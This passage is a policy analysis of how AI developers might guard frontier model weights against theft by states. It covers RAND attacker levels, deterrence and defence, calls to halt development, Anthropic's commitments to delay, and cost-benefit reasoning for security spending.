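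The problem of unknown capabilities also affects security. If a company's own testers fail to steal the weights, the system may be secure, or the testers may be less skilled than the state. RAND identified eight methods of attack that are probably beyond OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, and it assumes there are others unknown to security experts. A safety case based on security is therefore also a claim about the most a state could do, although Western governments have more relevant experience in security than in fields such as biological weapons.

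Security also can't stop a state from becoming a customer under a false name or using another company's published model. But it preserves the access advantage that makes evaluations of the monitored service informative, so developers need it even if they base their safety case mainly on tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers secure their whole development environment, including training infrastructure, because well-resourced states may target it.

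### Deterrence and defence

Deterrence and defence can still work when a state has its own model. Other countries can retaliate against a government's territory, economy or officials. However, deterrence depends on identifying the attacker, and on the attacker expecting a serious response. It might work against the use of a biological weapon, but it has not prevented espionage, including the 2025 campaign in which a state-sponsored group used Claude Code.

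Defence does not depend on knowing who the attacker is. For instance, disease surveillance can detect an outbreak regardless of which model, if any, helped to cause it. If a model crosses Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, the company plans to share findings with policymakers, including recommendations for early detection and response.

Defence's main weakness is that it can be slow, even when a fix is available. RAND describes ransomware that attackers used between 2015 and 2018 to exploit flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. It also cites automated scans that found known vulnerabilities or other security problems on about 40% of websites. A developer could reasonably delay a release to give defenders time, but it could not wait until all of them had caught up.

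### Halting development

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development when a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its safety claims. If regulators applied this standard to misuse by leading states, it would probably stop every frontier developer today, because none can show that its testers know every route known to scientists in a classified weapons programme. Supporters could reply that the standard is meant to halt development in such cases, though critics could object that no government will adopt a standard that nobody can meet.

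Anthropic dropped its own version of this rule, partly because careless competitors might carry on developing, but it still commits to delaying development in two situations. First, if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches their standard. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations.

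A pause by the leading company would slow down a state that depends on theft, even if weaker rivals carried on, because the state can't steal a model that nobody has trained. The benefit would be small if a rival was almost as advanced, and a pause would do nothing about weights that already exist or about a state with a strong programme of its own. To cover those, governments would have to agree on a halt, including the governments whose misuse the testers are worried about.

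Anthropic has given itself until 15 January 2027 to publish proposals for how policymakers could directly target the pace of AI development, or to explain why it decided not to.

### Where planning can stop

One objection to planning for the most a state could do is that nobody knows what that is, so no precaution is certain to be enough, and a cautious planner could add margins, guards and delays indefinitely.

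However, planners can decide when to stop adding precautions without knowing the maximum, as long as they know how much the next precaution would change. Suppose a developer estimates that basic security costs $10 million a year and leaves a 20% annual chance that a state steals the weights, while stronger security costs $50 million and leaves a 5% chance. The upgrade removes 15 percentage points of risk for $40 million. A third option, at $500 million, would cost another $450 million and could remove at most the remaining five points, even if it worked perfectly. Whether that is worth paying depends on how bad the theft would be.

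The state's true ability still matters because the estimates depend on it. If the state is much stronger than the developer assumed, the $50 million option might leave a 30% chance of theft, and the most expensive option could be worth the money. The developer should therefore check whether its decision would change across the range of attackers that experts consider plausible. If the same option is best against all of them, the developer can act without settling the state's maximum ability. Otherwise, better information about the attacker is worth paying for.

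The other access routes also limit how much security is worthwhile. Once a state can download or train an equally capable model, guarding one company's weights more closely does little to keep the capability from that state. The same money might do more good spent on defence.

A developer can also publicly commit to withstanding a specific level of attacker on RAND's scale. An OC4 operation has a rough budget, staff and timetable, so a security team can plan for it and an auditor can judge the plan. The developer would have to admit that it lacked adequate protection against OC5, and governments would then know that they were responsible for dealing with such an operation.
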